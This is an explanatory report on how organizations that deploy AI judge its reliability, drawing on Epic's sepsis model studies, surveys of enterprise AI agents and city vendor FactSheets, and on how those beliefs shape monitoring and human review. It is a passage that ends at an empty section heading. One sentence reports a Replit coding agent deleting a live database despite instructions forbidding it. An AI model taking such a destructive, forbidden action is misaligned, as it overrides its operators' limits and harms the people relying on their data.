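# What Organizations That Use AI Believe About Its Reliability, and How That Shapes Oversight

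## Who deploys AI, what reliability means, and where belief enters oversight

Most hospitals, city governments and companies that use artificial intelligence buy a system or receive one as a feature of software they already own. They then have to decide how closely to watch it. A deploying organization uses an AI system in its own work, and a provider is the company that builds or sells the system. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the Act's definitions, describes a provider as developing a system and marketing it under its own name, and a "deployer" as using a system under its own authority.

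An organization that deploys AI seldom sees how the system works inside. It relies on beliefs about how often the system is wrong, whether it treats people evenly, and how it tends to fail. Those beliefs come from sales material, colleagues, news stories and daily use, and they influence how much supervision the organization pays for.

### A sepsis score in the patient record

Epic Systems sells patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals. The software includes a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors find hard to recognize early. Every 15 minutes, the model uses the data in the patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. When the score crosses a threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert appears on a clinician's screen.

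Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals began using it. In 2021, researchers in Michigan tested it on nearly 40,000 hospitalizations. When they compared a patient who developed sepsis with one who did not, the model gave the first patient the higher score 63 percent of the time, against the 76 to 83 percent on Epic's fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. On this measure, called AUROC, 50 percent is no better than a coin flip and 100 percent is perfect.

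A second version came out in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so its figure was about right for this version, after being much too high for the first. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organizations were still using the old one.

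In such a hospital, the beliefs of people in several roles affect oversight, and one person may fill two of these roles. An executive decides whether the system goes live and how much to spend on monitoring it. A procurement officer decides what evidence to demand from the provider and what to write into the contract. IT or risk staff set the alert threshold, run any tests and track performance after launch. The front-line reviewer, here a nurse or physician, decides whether to act on an alert. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of labor for an AI tool that reads head scans: radiologists correct single outputs, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many of them, and a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain patients.

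Their beliefs can differ without anyone being misinformed. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the model's AUROC was 0.92, four out of five visits that it flagged at the study's threshold did not involve sepsis. An executive who has read the AUROC and a nurse who has dealt with the false alarms will probably want the budget spent differently.

### What one accuracy figure leaves out

The error rate is the share of a system's outputs that are wrong for the task at hand. Used alone, it can rank a useless system above a useful one. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, examined the second Epic model at three hospitals near Boston while it ran without sending alerts to staff. Sepsis occurred in 3.3 percent of 31,951 hospitalizations. At the threshold Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the model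 flagged 62 percent of the sepsis cases and correctly did not flag 87.6 percent of the others, for an error rate of about 13 percent. A system that never flagged anyone would have had an error rate of 3.3 percent.

Reliability is broader than accuracy and means how consistently a system does what it is meant to do under the conditions in which it is used. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also includes a period of time in its definition, which can be the system's whole life. To judge reliability from an accuracy figure, an organization has to know at least whose cases the test used, which errors are most serious, and whether the errors cluster.

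The four sites that Wong and colleagues studied show how much the cases matter. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Visits with sepsis, among those the model scored | Score threshold needed | Flagged visits that had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
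| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

The model has a higher AUROC at MetroHealth than at Oregon, but a larger share of its alerts at MetroHealth are false because sepsis is rarer among the patients there. A hospital that copied its threshold from another could have a very different number of alerts and missed cases. The first version also did worse in centers with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. NIST advises pairing any accuracy measurement with a test set that represents the conditions of expected use, but Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients.

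The result depends on how predictions are scored, even for the same patients. When Tuttle and colleagues scored by hospitalization, the AUROC was 0.86, with 6 false alerts for every true one. When they scored each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff, and Wong and colleagues recommend doing so. In the Boston data, muting for eight hours lowered the AUROC to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been timely. The Boston hospitals had not tuned the model to their own patients, as the other four systems had, so a hospital that does may get better results.

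Errors also differ in how much harm they do. A false sepsis alert takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, while a missed case can be fatal. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most failures of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks and take actions themselves, are benign, but a few are catastrophic. For example, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Such a failure would barely change an average taken over thousands of harmless tasks.

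How easily people can catch an AI agent's errors depends on whether the errors cluster on particular tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run each task several times and give it a consistency score of $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed. Suppose two agents are each right 80 percent of the time. The first always succeeds on 80 percent of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so every task scores 1. The second succeeds on any given task in four runs out of five, so every task scores 0.36. An organization that learns which tasks the first agent fails can send only those to a person. The second agent could be wrong on any task, but running a task twice and comparing the answers will expose some of its errors, a check that would not work on the first agent.

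A failure mode is a particular way a system can go wrong, such as a language model inventing sources or skipping part of a task. Epic itself points out that its sepsis model's scores are too unstable to use in a patient's first hour, without a blood count. At the University of Michigan, 30 percent of sepsis cases met the definition of sepsis during that period. A hospital that knows about this failure mode can screen new arrivals some other way, which it would have no reason to do if it knew only the model's AUROC.

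Neutrality means not favoring one group, party or viewpoint over another. For a chatbot that answers citizens' questions, the concern may be political viewpoint. For a sepsis score, it is patient groups, and whether the score favors one group can depend on the measure used. In the Boston study, the model caught 67 percent of sepsis cases among patients over 69 and 35 percent among those under 34, but it also raised far more false alarms about the older patients. NIST stresses that bias can arise without prejudice, for example from samples that do not represent the people a system will be used on.

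### Three decisions about oversight

Beliefs about these properties influence three choices. The first is how intensively to monitor the system, meaning how often and how thoroughly to measure its performance after launch. A hospital might check every month what share of sepsis cases the system missed, or it might never check. The second is how much human review to staff, meaning how many people check individual outputs and how long they get for each. The third is what to report as an incident, meaning an event in which the system caused harm or nearly did. If a patient deteriorates and the system gave no alert, the hospital can record either a failure of the AI system or an ordinary missed diagnosis, and only the first record will reach anyone who oversees the system.

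The AI Act contains the same three elements. Deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, monitor the system's operation, and inform the provider and the authorities of serious incidents, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. These duties start to apply in December 2027 at the earliest. Deployers can still organize their own resources, so how closely they check a system still depends largely on how much checking they think it needs.

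### How belief, checking and evidence feed each other

An organization that believes a system is accurate checks less of its output, so it finds fewer errors that would weaken that belief. The belief then affects how much it checks next. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates this loop. Its simulated users get accurate information about the AI only when they verify an output. When they use an output without verifying it, they get a noisier signal that is biased toward optimism, because unnoticed mistakes look like successes.

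Suppose an office receives 1,000 AI-written letters a month and 50 of them contain an error. Wary staff who check 200 at random find about ten errors. Confident staff who check 20 should expect to find one, but the chance that they find none is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 percent. They therefore get a clean report roughly one month in three, and each clean report looks like a reason to check even less. Wary staff would also usually miss a grave error that occurs in one letter per thousand, because a random sample of 200 would not include that letter in about four months out of five.

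Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that satisfactory use builds up reliance faster than the evidence warrants, and that severe failures are too rare to correct it. They call the result "calibration debt" but do not measure it. Over-trust can also look like productivity. In the formal model of *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a worker who believes the AI's error rate is lower always spends less time checking, and the skipped checking time is counted as time the AI saved. An organization that judges its AI by hours saved would then reward the people who check least.

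The loop is well worked out in models, but its application to whole organizations is mostly inferred from what individuals do, and it may not always operate. People may check out of habit. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises this possibility for everyday chatbot use, where looking up a fact takes little effort, and notes that earlier work had not directly tested whether trust reduces checking there. Evidence may also fail to change the belief, or change it without changing what people do. Both are among the breakdowns that *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes. The design of the work can also make checking necessary regardless of belief. In the model of *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), people check less as the assistant seems more reliable, except on tasks they cannot complete without checking.

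Organizations have a harder time than individuals learning how reliable an AI system is, because the person who sees the errors is rarely the person who sets the budget. A nurse may know within a week that most alerts are false, but unless somebody counts them and reports the count to the executive, the executive will keep believing the sales presentation. Expertise matters too. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a workshop participant who warned that organizations with too few AI experts leave gaps in their monitoring, "leading to blind spots and overconfidence." This is one practitioner's opinion, but it describes the same pattern, in which people stay too confident because they don't see the errors.

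### Trusting too much and trusting too little

Over-trust is believing a system is more reliable than it is, and under-trust is believing it is less reliable. Both are beliefs, while reliance is behavior, which may not match what people believe.

Over-trust lets errors take effect. A ward that treats the absence of a sepsis alert as an all-clear will overlook many patients, since at the threshold Wong and colleagues used, the model misses 40 percent of the sepsis cases it scores. Under-trust wastes staff time on needless checks and loses the benefit of correct outputs that people ignore. When the sepsis model was right, its alert came a median of 2 to 10 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, depending on the site. A clinician who dismisses every alert loses that head start, though the study did not test whether it saves lives. A hospital that learned to distrust the first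 version in 2021 and never looked again would now be under-trusting the second, which did better at all four sites.

As models improve, organizations lose more by trusting them too little. In late 2026 the strongest general-purpose models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled professional a day or more, and an organization that has people redo all such work gives up most of the gain. But reliability has risen more slowly than ability. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, general research assistance and customer service, and found that overall reliability improved only slightly. The newest models broke rules much less often and were better at estimating their overall chance of success, but they still gave inconsistent results on repeated runs. Most models performed well even when a software tool failed in the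 middle of a task, but many still did worse when the instructions were merely reworded. Staff who expect an AI system to have trouble where a person would are therefore liable to check the wrong things, whether they trust it too much or too little overall.

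## How to find out what an organization believes about its AI, and what surveys show

An organization has to find out what it believes about an AI system's reliability before it can judge whether it trusts the system too much or too little, and often nobody has written that belief down. A board member or regulator can send out a questionnaire, interview people, or infer the belief from what the organization lets the system do unchecked. These methods can produce very different results for the same organization.

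### Questionnaires, interviews and conduct

A questionnaire can reach many organizations cheaply, and researchers can track trends by repeating it with the same wording. But usually only one person per organization answers, and that person may be guessing about everyone else. *Thinking Ahead Report 2026* (2026), from the IT services company UST, notes that its data reflect what senior leaders "believe and intend", which can differ from what happens in daily operations.

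Depending on the wording, a writer could use the same survey to report that a third of developers trust AI or that almost none do. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed more than 49,000 developers for *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that the company put trust in the accuracy of AI tools at 33 percent in one place and 29 percent in another, while only 3 percent of developers said they "highly" trusted the output.

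Figures also change meaning as people repeat them. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Six Challenges of Agentic AI and How to Overcome Them*, write that 85 percent of enterprises are working on AI agents and 5 percent have one in production that earns a meaningful return. The headline they link to describes the 5 percent as those that trust agents enough to release them. Ellison (2026), in *85% of Enterprises Are Testing AI Agents. Only 5% Are Running Them*, credits the same two figures to Cisco and takes the 5 percent to be everyone with agents in production. Readers need the original survey question to tell whether respondents were asked about profit, trust or use. DORA, Google's research program on software teams, publishes its full *Survey Questions*, so readers can easily check what its respondents were asked.

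Interviews are better than questionnaires at showing what a belief is based on. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports on one-hour structured interviews with 15 professionals at companies that had built AI into their core business. Ten of them raised the problem of having to put "blind faith" in third parties' compliance, and 11 mentioned too much reliance on good faith and assumptions. On a questionnaire, some of them might have said only that they trust their providers, but in an interview they could explain that they had no way to check. The interviews are good evidence that the problem exists but poor evidence of how common it is, because the sample was small, the researchers recruited through their own professional networks, and everyone they interviewed worked in Ireland or the UK.

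Conduct is harder to fake than an answer, but it reveals less about belief than it seems to. Suppose an organization thinks a share $p$ of outputs are wrong. An error that takes effect costs $L$, reviewing one output costs $c$, and reviewers have a catch rate of $r$, meaning that they notice and correct that share of the errors. If the organization weighs only these costs, review is worth paying for when $p \cdot r \cdot L > c$. Skipping review therefore implies only that

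$$p < \frac{c}{rL}.$$

Suppose a review costs 2 dollars and reviewers catch 80 percent of errors. If an error costs 50 dollars, an organization that skips review must believe the error rate is below 5 percent. If an error costs 5 dollars, it could believe that nearly half the outputs are wrong and still skip review. It might also doubt that its reviewers catch many errors, or never have thought about the question.

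An organization's later statements can help show what it believed about its AI. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that Ford handed vehicle quality checks to automated systems and let go of veteran engineers who had done that work. An outsider could have read this as confidence in the technology or as ordinary cost cutting. In June 2026 Ford put 350 experienced engineers back on quality, and Charles Poon, a vice president, said that "mistakenly we thought" introducing AI and feeding it the design requirements would produce a high-quality product. His statement suggests that Ford trusted the AI too much, although it is one executive's account after the fact.

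Organizations usually don't state what they believe about their AI, so their beliefs have to be inferred from what they do. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports that the median enterprise in a survey ran three platforms for coordinating AI agents at once, and takes this as a sign that companies do not fully trust any single vendor. Plumb also mentions that companies want to stay flexible and avoid lock-in. Departments that buy software without consulting each other would produce the same pattern.

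### VentureBeat's surveys of companies with AI agents

The technology news site VentureBeat ran surveys in June, July and August 2026 on how companies test AI agents and how far companies let them act alone. The main question is whether a company lets changes go into production (the live systems that customers use) on the basis of automated tests alone, without a person's approval. The answers therefore describe companies' conduct and plans rather than their opinions.

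*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on respondents at companies with autonomous agents. The share who already let agents make some production changes, or were building toward allowing it within a year, fell from 75 percent in July to 56 percent in August. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 percent. The June figures below come from VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), and some of the July figures come from *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Renascence.

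| | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 157 | 108 | 140 |
| Allow production changes without human review, or are building toward it | 66% | 75% | 56% |
| Expect to keep human approval | not given | 20% | 42% |
| Had a system pass internal tests and then fail in front of customers in the past year | 50% | 49% | 61% |
| Fully trust automated evaluation | 5% | 13% | not given |

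The rows are less comparable across months than they look. The 56 percent for August excludes the 16 percent of respondents whose companies have no autonomous agents, while the June figure may include them. Including them lowers the August figure to 47 percent. The 61 percent for August covers only companies that test before launch, while the earlier figures may also include companies that don't.

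The 56 percent combines the 32 percent who already exempt specific low-risk agents or changes from human review with the 24 percent who are still building the means to do so. It does not mean that most of these companies have given up human review.

The overall share of respondents allowing or building toward unreviewed changes fell to 56 percent between July and August, and the change in the mix of respondents cannot explain the fall. Buyers, meaning those with the final say on buying AI, made up 53 percent of the August group, up from 44 percent in July. Among them, the share allowing or building toward unreviewed changes fell from 88 to 61 percent. The larger proportion of buyers should have raised the overall share. If buyers were as common among companies with agents as in the whole sample, about 65 percent of the other respondents were allowing or building toward unreviewed changes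 in July. Applying July's rates to August's mix then gives an overall share of about 77 percent.

Sampling is the bigger worry. VentureBeat's respondents were readers and panel members who chose to answer, and each month brought a separate group. People whose agents had just failed may have been keener to answer in August, for example. About 118 of the August respondents worked at companies with agents, so even if they were a random sample, the 56 percent would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The fall from 75 percent is too large for chance of that kind to explain, but a rise of 9 points followed by a fall of 19 within two months looks at least partly like a change in who answered. VentureBeat's *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* advised treating the June results as "directional, not precise," which seems right for August too. The August result is decent evidence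 that many companies with agents want to keep a person in charge of releases, but weak evidence of a trend.

The 61 percent is the share of companies whose systems passed testing and then failed in front of customers, not an error rate. A company counts after a single failure in 12 months, whether it runs one agent or 200, and a company with more agents has more chances to fail. The figure does show that passing an internal test doesn't guarantee that a system will work for customers, and that most of these companies have learned this first-hand.

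In July, full trust in automated testing rose mainly among companies that had not yet had a customer-facing failure, according to VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*. This fits the feedback loop in which people who see no errors grow more confident. But companies that had already had a failure were the most likely to be removing human review. This may be because companies with many agents have both more failures and more to gain from dropping review. The published results do not separate the effect of a failure from the effect of running more agents, so they can't show that failures make companies less careful.

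The share of respondents who expected to keep human approval doubled from July to August, but the share who expected human review to be the area of reliability spending that grew most barely changed, going from 31 to 30 percent. Meanwhile, use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31 to 59 percent. Respondents were apparently running more automated tests while becoming less willing to let those tests decide alone.

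### Other surveys, and who paid for them

Four other surveys from 2026 cover similar topics. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers. *Agents on a leash* (Stack Overflow, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, and *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (PYMNTS, 2026) on one of 60 technology executives. *Companies Are Investing in AI, Despite Trusting It Less* (Mousicos, 2026) covers a survey by Riverbed, which sells software for monitoring IT systems.

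| Reported by | Who answered | Who ran it | Main result on trust or autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pogorelec | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with over $500 million in revenue, in seven sectors | Vanson Bourne, a research firm, probably for the consultancy Avanade, whose CEO comments on the results | 54% to 59%, depending on the type of AI, say it can act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without approval |
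| Stack Overflow | 1,100 developers and other professionals, late April | Stack Overflow | 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot; 60% block unapproved system changes |
| PYMNTS | 60 senior technology executives at US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, May | PYMNTS, a news and research company | No company fully allows autonomous action; 85% to 100%, depending on the industry, limit agents to looking things up |
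| Mousicos | IT professionals | Riverbed | 63% spend more on AI, while hesitation rose 4 points |

The question behind the first row counts any company whose AI works within defined rules without routine review, which describes a great deal of ordinary automation. One of the five categories is robotic process automation, software that repeats fixed steps such as copying invoice data, and companies ran it unattended long before they had AI agents. The respondents were managers describing their own teams, so the figures show what managers think is running.

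The PYMNTS figures are less exact than they sound. The 60 executives came from wholesale, retail and construction. If they split evenly, each industry had about 20, and the 5 percent of retailers that let an agent act with human approval would be a single company. The article also alternates between what companies allow and what they "would" grant, so the figures could describe current practice or a hypothetical. Wholesalers used AI for 35 of the 75 tasks PYMNTS tracked, but none let an agent do more than look things up. Despite the small sample and unclear wording, this suggests that wholesalers accept AI as a source of drafts and analysis but keep decisions for people.

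Survey results deserve some suspicion when the sponsor stands to gain from them. Deccan Chronicle's *57% of Enterprises Deploy GenAI, but Just 15% Have Purpose-Built AI Testing* (2026) covers a survey of 101 US quality and technology leaders by HFS Research and QualiZeal, a company that sells software testing. In 37 percent of the companies running AI in production, no named function was accountable for its quality. The answers may well be honest, but a company that sells testing benefits when a survey finds too little of it, and it can choose questions likely to produce that result. When asked whether their organization needs a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, 87 percent of the 3,600 decision-makers said yes, but that question is hard to answer no to. Sponsors have less room to steer the answers when a question is about a concrete practice, such as whether anyone is accountable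 for quality.

Independent evidence would be more credible, but there is less of it, and it also has limitations. McCormack and colleagues' academic interview study has a small sample. Stack Overflow publishes every respondent's answers to its annual survey, so outsiders can recalculate the results, but Our World in Data (2026) warns that the respondents chose to take part and are not a random sample of developers. None of the business surveys above is known to use a random sample of organizations, so they can't establish what share of all companies trust their AI. They are even less informative about city governments, which they hardly cover.

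### Why high trust appears beside high worry

The surveys cover different things, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. More than half of the 3,600 decision-makers in Vanson Bourne's survey have AI that acts without routine review, while most of Stack Overflow's respondents rarely or never let an agent run alone, and none of the PYMNTS companies fully allows it. A chatbot that answers questions about opening hours and an agent that rewrites a payment system can both act without review, but hardly anyone would trust them equally. A company that uses AI only for simple tasks like the first could truthfully tell Vanson Bourne that its AI acts without routine review and tell PYMNTS that it doesn't fully allow agents to run alone.

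Some apparent contradictions come from the word "fully". In June, VentureBeat found that 5 percent of companies fully trusted automated evaluation, while 66 percent allowed releases that depended on it or were building toward them. Jenkins-Smalley reports in *Insight to Impact* that a 2025 Avanade survey found 96 percent of mid-sized companies used AI to guide decisions and 26 percent fully trusted its outputs. Neither pair of figures is inconsistent, because people use advice from colleagues they don't fully trust, and for a low-risk change it can be sensible to skip review while expecting some errors.

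An organization's spending on AI is weak evidence that it believes the AI is reliable. In the Riverbed survey, 91 percent of companies said the returns on their AI projects had met or exceeded their goals, up from 87 percent in 2025, even as hesitation rose. A system that drafts 1,000 letters and gets 50 wrong can save a lot of money and still need a careful reader. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) found that 61 percent of leaders expected most of their AI agents to be generally autonomous within four years, but this is also weak evidence of how far they trust the agents they have now.

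A manager can think a system is good and still worry that colleagues rely on it too heavily. Of the 3,600 decision-makers, 45 percent believed their staff used AI output without checking whether it was accurate or suitable, and 37 percent said AI had caused confusion about who owns a decision. Some of this worry comes from experience, since 46 percent of companies that had rolled out AI quickly reported security, privacy, regulatory or compliance problems.

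*AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 62 percent of IT professionals use agents to diagnose outages and 56 percent cannot measure the quality of the agents' output. Even if both figures cover all respondents, at least 18 percent use agents to diagnose outages but cannot measure the quality of their output. These respondents may have strong opinions about the agents' reliability, but they have no measurements to support them.

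### Executives and the people who do the work

Executives seem more enthusiastic than their staff about AI's benefits. In *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of 8,989 people by the consultancy BCG, 60 percent of leaders reported that AI saved them at least a workday a week, compared with 42 percent of office workers without managerial duties who used AI regularly. The VentureBeat results show a similar gap on oversight. In July, 88 percent of buyers were at companies allowing or building toward unreviewed changes, compared with roughly 65 percent of other respondents by the calculation above. By August the gap had narrowed to about 61 percent against 50 percent. The buyers and other respondents worked at different companies, so the gap may reflect differences between the companies rather than the jobs.

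It is much less clear whether executives also believe that AI is more accurate. Stack Overflow's summary says that leaders think the benefits outweigh concerns about cost, accuracy and security, while developers remain worried. But in its breakdown by job, 79 percent of senior executives were concerned about accuracy, compared with 61 percent of full-stack developers. Neither deserves much weight. The breakdown gives identical figures for students and engineering managers on five of the six statements and almost identical ones on the sixth, which is probably an error. The executives' answers on how often they use agents are 50, 14, 7, 0, 14 and 14 percent. These are all close to multiples of one fourteenth, which would fit a group of only 14 or 28 people.

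The wording again makes a large difference across the whole sample. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports that about 47 percent strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier to using agents, down from 57 percent a year earlier, while 82 percent had at least some concern about it. Experience seems to matter as well as rank. *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* (The Decoder) reports that 20 percent of veteran developers highly distrusted AI tools in the 2025 survey.

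When executives and staff disagree, they have often seen different parts of the same project. In *AI enthusiasts are in a race against time*, Majors (2026) recalls a conference talk by a presenter who had used AI to finish rewrites in weeks instead of a year. Managers in the audience wanted to show the recording to their reluctant engineers. But Majors knew other people at the presenter's company, who called the projects a horror show and said some teams were still cleaning up months later. This is one anecdote, and the two accounts may both be accurate, but a survey that reached only the presenter would have recorded a success.

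### Questions that reveal a belief precisely

"Do you trust your AI?" combines a guess about errors with a view of how much they matter and a feeling about the technology. More specific questions separate these, and a deploying organization can put them to its own staff in an afternoon. For each system and each task:

- **Out of the next 100 outputs, how many do you expect to be wrong in a way that matters?** A number can turn out to be mistaken, which "fairly reliable" cannot.
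- **What is that number based on?** The answer might be the provider's figures, a test on the organization's own cases, daily use, or nothing in particular.
- **Which error do you expect most often, and which would do the most damage?** Someone who can't name a failure mode is unlikely to be looking for one.
- **For which people, topics or viewpoints would you expect it to do worse?** This brings out beliefs about neutrality, which a question about overall accuracy misses.
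- **What did the system do last month that nobody checked?** Asking about last month keeps plans out of the answer, and the system's logs can confirm it.
- **What result would make you add checks, and what would make you remove some?** If no result would, the amount of checking depends on something other than beliefs about reliability.

The executive who approved the system, the person who bought it, the staff who run it and the people who review its output should each estimate how often it makes errors before hearing the others' estimates. Suppose the executive expects 1 error in 100 outputs and the reviewer expects 20. In a random sample of 200 outputs, the executive's estimate implies about 2 errors and the reviewer's about 40, so carefully checking the sample would show whose estimate is closer.

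## Reading a provider's claims about accuracy and limits

Before an organization runs an AI system itself, most of what it believes about the system's accuracy comes from the provider. Epic's accuracy figure was about right for one of its two sepsis models and much too high for the other. A hospital could not have told which figure to believe without knowing how Epic arrived at them.

### What each kind of document covers

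A buyer will usually come across several kinds of document, each with its own gaps.

| Form | What a buyer can learn from it | What it tends to omit |
|---|---|---|
| Sales material | Intended benefits, sometimes with a headline figure | How the provider measured the figure |
| Benchmark score | How the system compares with others on the same fixed set of tasks | How it does on the buyer's own cases |
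| Model card or system card | The developer's tests of a model, its intended uses and known limits | What another company has built on top of the model |
| Fact sheet | The provider's answers to a standard list of questions | Anything the provider prefers not to publish |
| Disclaimer | That the system can be wrong | How often, and on what |
| Contract | What the provider has to deliver and who bears which losses | Any sales claim that nobody wrote into it |

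A model card is a developer's description of an AI model, and a system card covers the model together with the safeguards and tools around it. Either can be a good guide to the underlying model's weaknesses, but many companies that sell AI tools build them on another developer's model. Suppose a city buys a permit-review tool whose maker uses one of OpenAI's models. OpenAI may warn in its card that the model sometimes invents facts, but the card won't show how often the tool misreads the local zoning code, because OpenAI didn't test the tool. The card also covers only one version of the model, so it stops applying when the tool's maker switches to another.

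Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* that an impressive benchmark score may not carry over to real use, for example because the system learned from biased data.

Disclaimers do little, even for people who see them every day. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people handle wrong answers from AI systems and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, warnings made people more skeptical of AI in general but no less influenced by specific false statements. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising. They helped people catch errors in three kinds of task,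 though few studies have tried them. The experiments were about users rather than buyers, but the difference between general warnings and specific descriptions probably matters to both. A hospital can act on Epic's caution about scores in a patient's first hour, but not on "this system may make errors".

A disclaimer also gives the deploying organization only limited legal protection. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, a tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Courts in several countries have sanctioned lawyers who filed documents with citations that an AI system invented. Blanchard and colleagues note that the courts treated these as failures of professional checking rather than excusing them as errors of the tool.

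The contract determines what happens if a claim turns out to be false. If a salesperson promises 95 percent accuracy but the contract covers only access to the software, the organization may have little recourse when a quarter of the outputs are wrong. Even a contract that includes the 95 percent figure is hard to enforce unless it also states whose cases will be used to measure accuracy, who will measure it, and what the provider owes if the system falls short.

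### What providers wrote when cities asked

A public body that needs more information than a provider's marketing material gives can send the provider a list of questions. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments formed in 2023, wrote one called the AI FactSheet, with 23 open-ended questions on topics including training data, performance and intended use. More than 300 public organizations use it, and hundreds of providers have completed it. The coalition keeps a searchable public registry of completed FactSheets, and providers must submit one to join.

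In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined what cities get from these answers. They interviewed nine people from providers and ten from public agencies, for 60 to 90 minutes each, and read 39 FactSheets that providers had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers used a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, to score the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantial information).

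Providers were best at explaining what their systems were for. Sixteen of the 39 FactSheets received the top score on intended use and its limits. Only 7 received the top score on training data, while 10 received the middle score and 22 the lowest. One provider wrote that the customer's own staff had trained the model. Another mentioned "tens of thousands of images" but not what they showed.

Providers also said little about performance. In 21 of the 39 FactSheets, the provider gave no performance results, although the FactSheet has a question about them. In 18 of those 21, the provider named a measure, such as accuracy or word error rate, but gave no number. Other providers gave a number but described the test data only as "internal" or "proprietary". None had used a public dataset, so a city could not compare two products by their scores. Some answered with business results, such as a "70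 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". Those results are useful to a city, but they don't show whether the reports are accurate.

The scores measure how much a provider disclosed, so a provider with an excellent system could still score 1. The companies sampled had all chosen to deal with a coalition on AI governance, and Kuehnert and colleagues caution that the sample does not represent all providers. Companies that avoid such groups may well disclose less.

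### Why providers leave the numbers out

Several providers said in the interviews that they worry about competitors. US governments have to release many documents on request, so providers treat whatever they write to a city as public. One said that an answer "could get right into your competitor's hands." Another didn't want to describe the company's methods because "that's our edge." Small firms without lawyers were especially cautious. Other providers could not have answered fully, because a company that builds on a model such as GPT-4 often has no access to information about the model's training data.

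Many providers also saw the FactSheet as an advertisement, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Some buyers read it that way too. A finance specialist at one city said "I don't care about the programming" and wanted to know how the system solved the problem. Providers and buyers both acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed answers, and the coalition mainly reviews FactSheets for completeness. A provider that adds careful test results therefore takes a risk for little reward.

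According to economic theory, a buyer should be suspicious of a seller who stays silent. If sellers can prove their quality at no cost, the best one will do so. The next best then has a reason to do the same, and so on until only the worst stay silent. Erlei and colleagues note that in practice this process often stops early. The FactSheets fit that pattern, since disclosure is costly when competitors can read it, and a city cannot verify an internal test. When more than half the providers give no results, a blank answer is weak evidence that a particular product is bad.

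Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that a FactSheet works better as the start of a conversation than as an evaluation. They advise the coalition not to certify quality based on FactSheets alone, and advise cities to combine them with audits, pilots or tests. One provider wrote that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process". A city can't tell from this whether the system is biased, but it can ask who the reviewers are, what they see and how often they change an output. A privacy specialist at another city said one provider had done its best to answer the questions because it "felt safe in the relationship" and did not expect a trap. The interviews make this approach plausible, but the researchers did not measure whether cities that follow up get better information or choose better systems.

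### How much an incomplete figure helps

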